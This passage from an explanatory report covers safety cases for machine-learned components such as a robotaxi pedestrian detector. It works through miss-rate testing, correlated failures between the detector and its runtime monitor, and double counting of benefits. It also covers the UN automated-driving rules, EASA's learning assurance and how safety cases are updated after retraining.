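The developer still has to test this prediction. If the complete system has 12 silent misses in 100,000 encounters, the upper bound on its silent-miss rate is 194 per million at 95 percent confidence and the claim holds, but a 13th miss would raise the bound to 207 and the claim would fail. A system with a true rate of 129 per million would pass this test 47 percent of the time, so a prudent developer would plan a larger test. Without the monitor, the chance of passing would be 22 percent.

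After release, the fleet has 200,000 encounters a week and should average about 26 silent misses. The developer reopens the safety case if the weekly count reaches 40. That would happen by chance in less than 1 percent of weeks at the predicted rate, but in about half of weeks if the true rate rose to the limit.

### When the detector and monitor fail together

A developer with less test data might multiply the detector's miss rate by the monitor's, which is correct only if the two fail independently. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p, with a correlation ρ between their failures,

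```
P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)
```

| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Compared with the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 10% | 10 times |

A small correlation between safeguards' failures matters more when the failures are rarer. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, multiplying their failure rates gives a joint rate of one in a million, but a correlation of 0.01 makes the true rate 11 times as high.

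Testing the monitor on the detector's actual errors avoids assuming that the two fail independently, but it does not reduce the amount of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses at most one detector error in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 detector errors, all of which the monitor catches. If the detector makes one error per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes about 3 million encounters. Testing the pair directly to show at most one undetected error per million encounters takes the same number. Testers could collect errors faster in fog or glare, but the results would apply only to those conditions.

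### One fog limit counted twice

Double counting is harder to notice because each figure can be correct by itself. Suppose the robotaxi's fog alarm and image monitor are parts of one product. The supplier tests the product in all weather and correctly reports that it prevents 107 of the detector's 235 misses, or 46 percent.

The developer has already removed fog from the exposure figures, which lowers the expected misses from 235 to 155 per million. Reducing the 155 by the supplier's 46 percent gives 84 silent misses, but the correct figure is 128, because the 80 misses avoided in fog have lowered the total twice. With a limit of 100 per million, the system would pass when it should fail.

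Assigning each prevented miss to one measure, as in the table above, avoids counting it twice. The 12 silent misses in the test came from a car that already had its fog limit and monitor. That result already includes the benefit of both, so the developer must not subtract it again.

### Levels, numbers or a mixed argument

Engineers disagree about what kind of safety case a regulator should ask for, and some would extend integrity levels to AI. In 2023 Simon Diemert and colleagues proposed the AI-SIL, which combines a component's ordinary integrity level with the complexity of its task and requires stricter methods at higher levels. Integrity levels have worked for conventional software, and a buyer can write a level into a contract. But a trained network has no readable code for reviewers to check, and nobody has shown that following a list of training methods keeps a detector's miss rate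 below a given figure. A level could reasonably determine how independent the testers must be or how many people check each label, but the developer would still have to measure the miss rate.

Others want the safety case to state a number for the risk, because the public has to accept the harm and because later data can prove a number wrong, which is difficult with a word like "adequate". But testing before release cannot establish the lowest rates. A developer who must state a rate of 10⁻⁹ will have to multiply several larger rates together, and the result is only as reliable as the assumption that they are independent.

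In a mixed argument, the developer uses numbers where tests can support them and reasoned judgement elsewhere, and states how confident they are in each claim. This lets them include all the available evidence, from hardware failure rates to expert review. Critics can object that the developer writes the argument while wanting to release the product, and that a long document can hide a weak step. The developer can reduce these problems by recording defeaters and having outsiders look for more. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops for that purpose, but they concede that calculating confidence in a whole argument is still a research topic. In many cases, reviewers instead judge that the remaining doubts are no longer significant.

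If a safety case requires five claims to be true and the developer is 95 percent confident in each, the confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75 percent. To guarantee 95 percent overall, the developer would need 99 percent confidence in each claim.

The mixed argument is the most workable of these positions at present. It is convincing only if developers set the numerical limits before testing, such as the 2 silent misses in 10,000, so that they cannot dismiss a failed test as a matter of judgement.

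### What regulators accept

The new UN rules for automated driving require this kind of argument. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the rules' safety case approach with requiring every vehicle to reach a single performance figure. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, meaning organised procedures for handling risk throughout the product's life.

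Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares the two versions of the rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It is binding on countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The approval authority reviews the safety case and audits whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it.

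Despite the vote in June 2026, Regulation No. 185 will still fail if more than a fifth of the member countries object by the end of January 2027, according to the United Nations.

In the United States, the template has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start the process of adopting the rules into national law or explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party in January that China's regulation builds on the draft template and adds more detailed provisions.

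Approval authorities still have to work out how to judge a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a guidance document on the UN rules, listed for a UN session in November, covers the structure of the case. In October the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An approval authority could therefore have no agreed way to check some requirements.

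Two other papers from that month, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs, are directly relevant to learned components. One, from the UK, considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the assessment for every vehicle model. It warns that the requirements may be hard to divide, that companies may withhold information and that legal responsibility may be unclear. A detector's acceptable miss rate depends on the vehicle's brakes and planner, so a separate approval would also have to specify which vehicles it covers.

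The other paper, from Japan, concerns *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, from camera image to decision. Investigators may be unable to work out why such a model acted as it did. The argument for the pedestrian detector would not apply as it stands, because an end-to-end model need not produce a list of detected pedestrians that testers could check against those actually present. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and then consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

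The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for the learning process itself. Its 2024 concept paper sets objectives for "learning assurance", which covers data, training and verification in systems that assist or work with people. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. Like AMLAS, the approach follows the component through its development and still needs an aircraft-level safety target to determine how good the component must be.

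### Updating the case in operation

A safety case describes one version of a system, but developers retrain networks and cities change. If the robotaxi company retrains its detector, the crash budget and fog records remain valid as long as the rest of the car and its routes stay the same. The company needs new evidence for the detector's miss rate, the monitor's performance on those misses and the result of the 100,000 encounters. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that identifying the affected claims by hand is slow and error-prone, and that engineers tend to assume a change affects more than it does.

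Their proposed framework attaches labels to each claim that software can read. A label can name the runtime monitor that watches an assumption, the lowest acceptable confidence in the claim, and the estimated cost of renewing its evidence. The update then has four steps:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or the confidence in a claim falls below its threshold (0.95, for example), and the software marks the claim as reopened.
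2. Engineers collect the logs, incident reports and software changes that bear on it.
3. An impact analysis sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. The team renews the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, in an order that depends on their cost and their importance to safety. Software can repeat the cheap checks, and people handle the claims with the greatest consequences.

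Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the part that works before deployment. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. The program PRISM uses a model of the robot to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes. When the results or the properties required of the model change, a software plug-in rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case. Engineers still link the results of a second verification tool by hand.

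Automatically rechecking a safety case after each update works well for a controller with a few defined states, because a computer can repeat the whole analysis. A pedestrian detector has no comparable model of its states, and the most important evidence for its safety comes from encounters with people. Software could reopen the residual risk claim within seconds of an update, but a small test fleet might need months to collect another 100,000 encounters. Until then, the company has to keep the old version, restrict the new one or argue from older evidence that the new version is no worse.

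Some changes also require new claims in the safety case. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. During deployment, a new hazard emerged in which the system correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A monitor that only compared classifications with the correct diagnoses would have counted these cases as successes. The team had to reassess the hazard analysis.
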